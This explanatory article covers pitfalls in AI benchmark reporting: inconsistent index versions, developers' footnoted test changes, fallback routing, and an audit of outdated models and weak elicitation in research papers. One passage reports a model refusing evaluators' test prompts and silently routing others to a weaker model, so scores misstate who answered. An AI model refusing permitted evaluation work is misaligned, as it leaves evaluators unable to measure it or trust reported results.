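Fable leads Astra by 4.5 points on the older version of the index and trails it by 8 on the newer one. Each comparison is valid for its own version, but a reader who took one model's score from each table would get the size of the difference wrong, and possibly which model is ahead.

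OpenAI's table also chooses scores differently, reporting the maximum a model reached at any effort level. Some rows differ in other ways, so a reader has to check each one separately. On BenchCAD, the test of copying mechanical parts, Astra scored 95.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%, but OpenAI notes in a footnote that the Claude scores include three modifications that Anthropic made to the test. It doesn't state there whether Astra's test had them. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI used Claude scores from the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 row combines scores from different harnesses, with a footnote on Astra's.

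#### When a different model answers

With some recent models, readers can't be certain which model wrote the replies. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5. The model refused some test prompts and routed others to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench test, the fallback rate was 100%, so a "Fable 5" score there would largely measure Opus 4.8.

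The simplest remedy is to put the fallback in the model's name. Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* does this and also gives the effort level. Fable 5.2 ranked first on the index with a score of 65, but it took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, and wrote 275 million tokens in total, against a median of 72.8 million, so a buyer may reasonably prefer a model that scores a few points lower.

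### The developers' defence

Developers have good reasons for some of these mismatches. A rival's published score comes from people who know the model best and want it to do well, so copying that score can be fairer than running the model without their expertise. Running a rival's model can also fail. In its *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind says it used a rival's best available reasoning result when there was none at the maximum setting. It tried to fill some gaps through the rivals' APIs, but Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty replies on two science and mathematics olympiads, and GPT-5.2 at its xhigh level kept timing out on programming contests.

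Google DeepMind was right to leave those scores out of its table, because counting the empty replies as wrong answers would have measured a technical fault. OpenAI handled a similar problem differently. It ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, and had Claude Opus 5 answer wherever Fable 5.1 refused, which it disclosed in a footnote.

The defence works for gaps and unavoidable differences. It doesn't work when the developer has a matching score and emphasises another, as Google did in 2023 when it had GPT-4's 87.29% and wrote about the 86.4%. Footnotes also do little to correct a wrong heading, because people often repeat scores without the footnotes, as they did with ARC-AGI-3. Google's 2023 table was clearer than the one from June 2025 in this respect, because it printed the setting, such as "5-shot", directly under each score.

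Independent testing solves part of the problem. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* commits the company to testing all models under identical conditions, using prompts without examples, and publishing its prompt templates. Readers know who ran the tests and how, but a single shared prompt may still suit some models better than others.

### Old models and weak elicitation in research papers

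Academic researchers have less reason than developers to make one model look good, but their results take longer to appear. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models in published evaluations trailed the best ones available. They searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For 12,668 of these, they could place the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

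According to the September 2026 version of the audit, the median paper tested a model 10.45 index points behind the best public model at the time of the test, and this gap grew by about 4 points a year. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the models were tested, but only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who reported dates may have chosen models more carefully, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would make the models in the other papers look more outdated than they were. There is a lag on either measure, but the larger figure is much less certain.

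#### Separating the two effects

Neither figure includes weak elicitation. The index gives a model one score however a paper prompted it, so a researcher who tested the best model with a terrible prompt would have a gap of zero. Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three problems:

- *Temporal lag*: the tested model is older than the best one available.
- *Tier lag*: the researchers chose a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o.
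- *Underspecified configuration*: the paper does not report settings such as reasoning mode, tools or prompt.

The index gap reflects the first two. For the third, the audit measures only what papers disclose. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off. Some of the others may have elicited the models well without describing how, so a missing description does not prove that the setting was bad. The audit did not re-run any tests, so it cannot identify which papers' conclusions would change with a newer model or a better setting.

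Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such losses could compound by multiplying several together, which leaves about 12% of the best model's ability. They warn that the example treats the losses as independent and that four of its factors mix a change of setting with a change of model. For instance, the factor for reasoning also replaces Claude Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4. The 12% is therefore not an estimate of how much poor elicitation lowers measured ability.

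To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setting, a tester needs scores for the old and new models in both the weak and strong settings. Anthropic's Chartography results include all four. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 17.0% without tools and 75.0% with them, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with them.

Suppose a paper tested Opus 4.8 without tools and concluded that "AI" can read only 17% of specialised charts. Fable 5.1 with tools scores 69.2 points higher. Switching to the newer model first adds 25.6 points, and then adding tools adds 43.6. Adding tools first adds 58.0 points, and then switching models adds 11.2. On this test, tools add more than the newer model in either order, but how much each adds depends on which change comes first.

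Most papers report only one of the four scores. Still, an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts in the audit state conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist for authors and offer readers a web tool that looks up a paper by its DOI (its permanent identifier).
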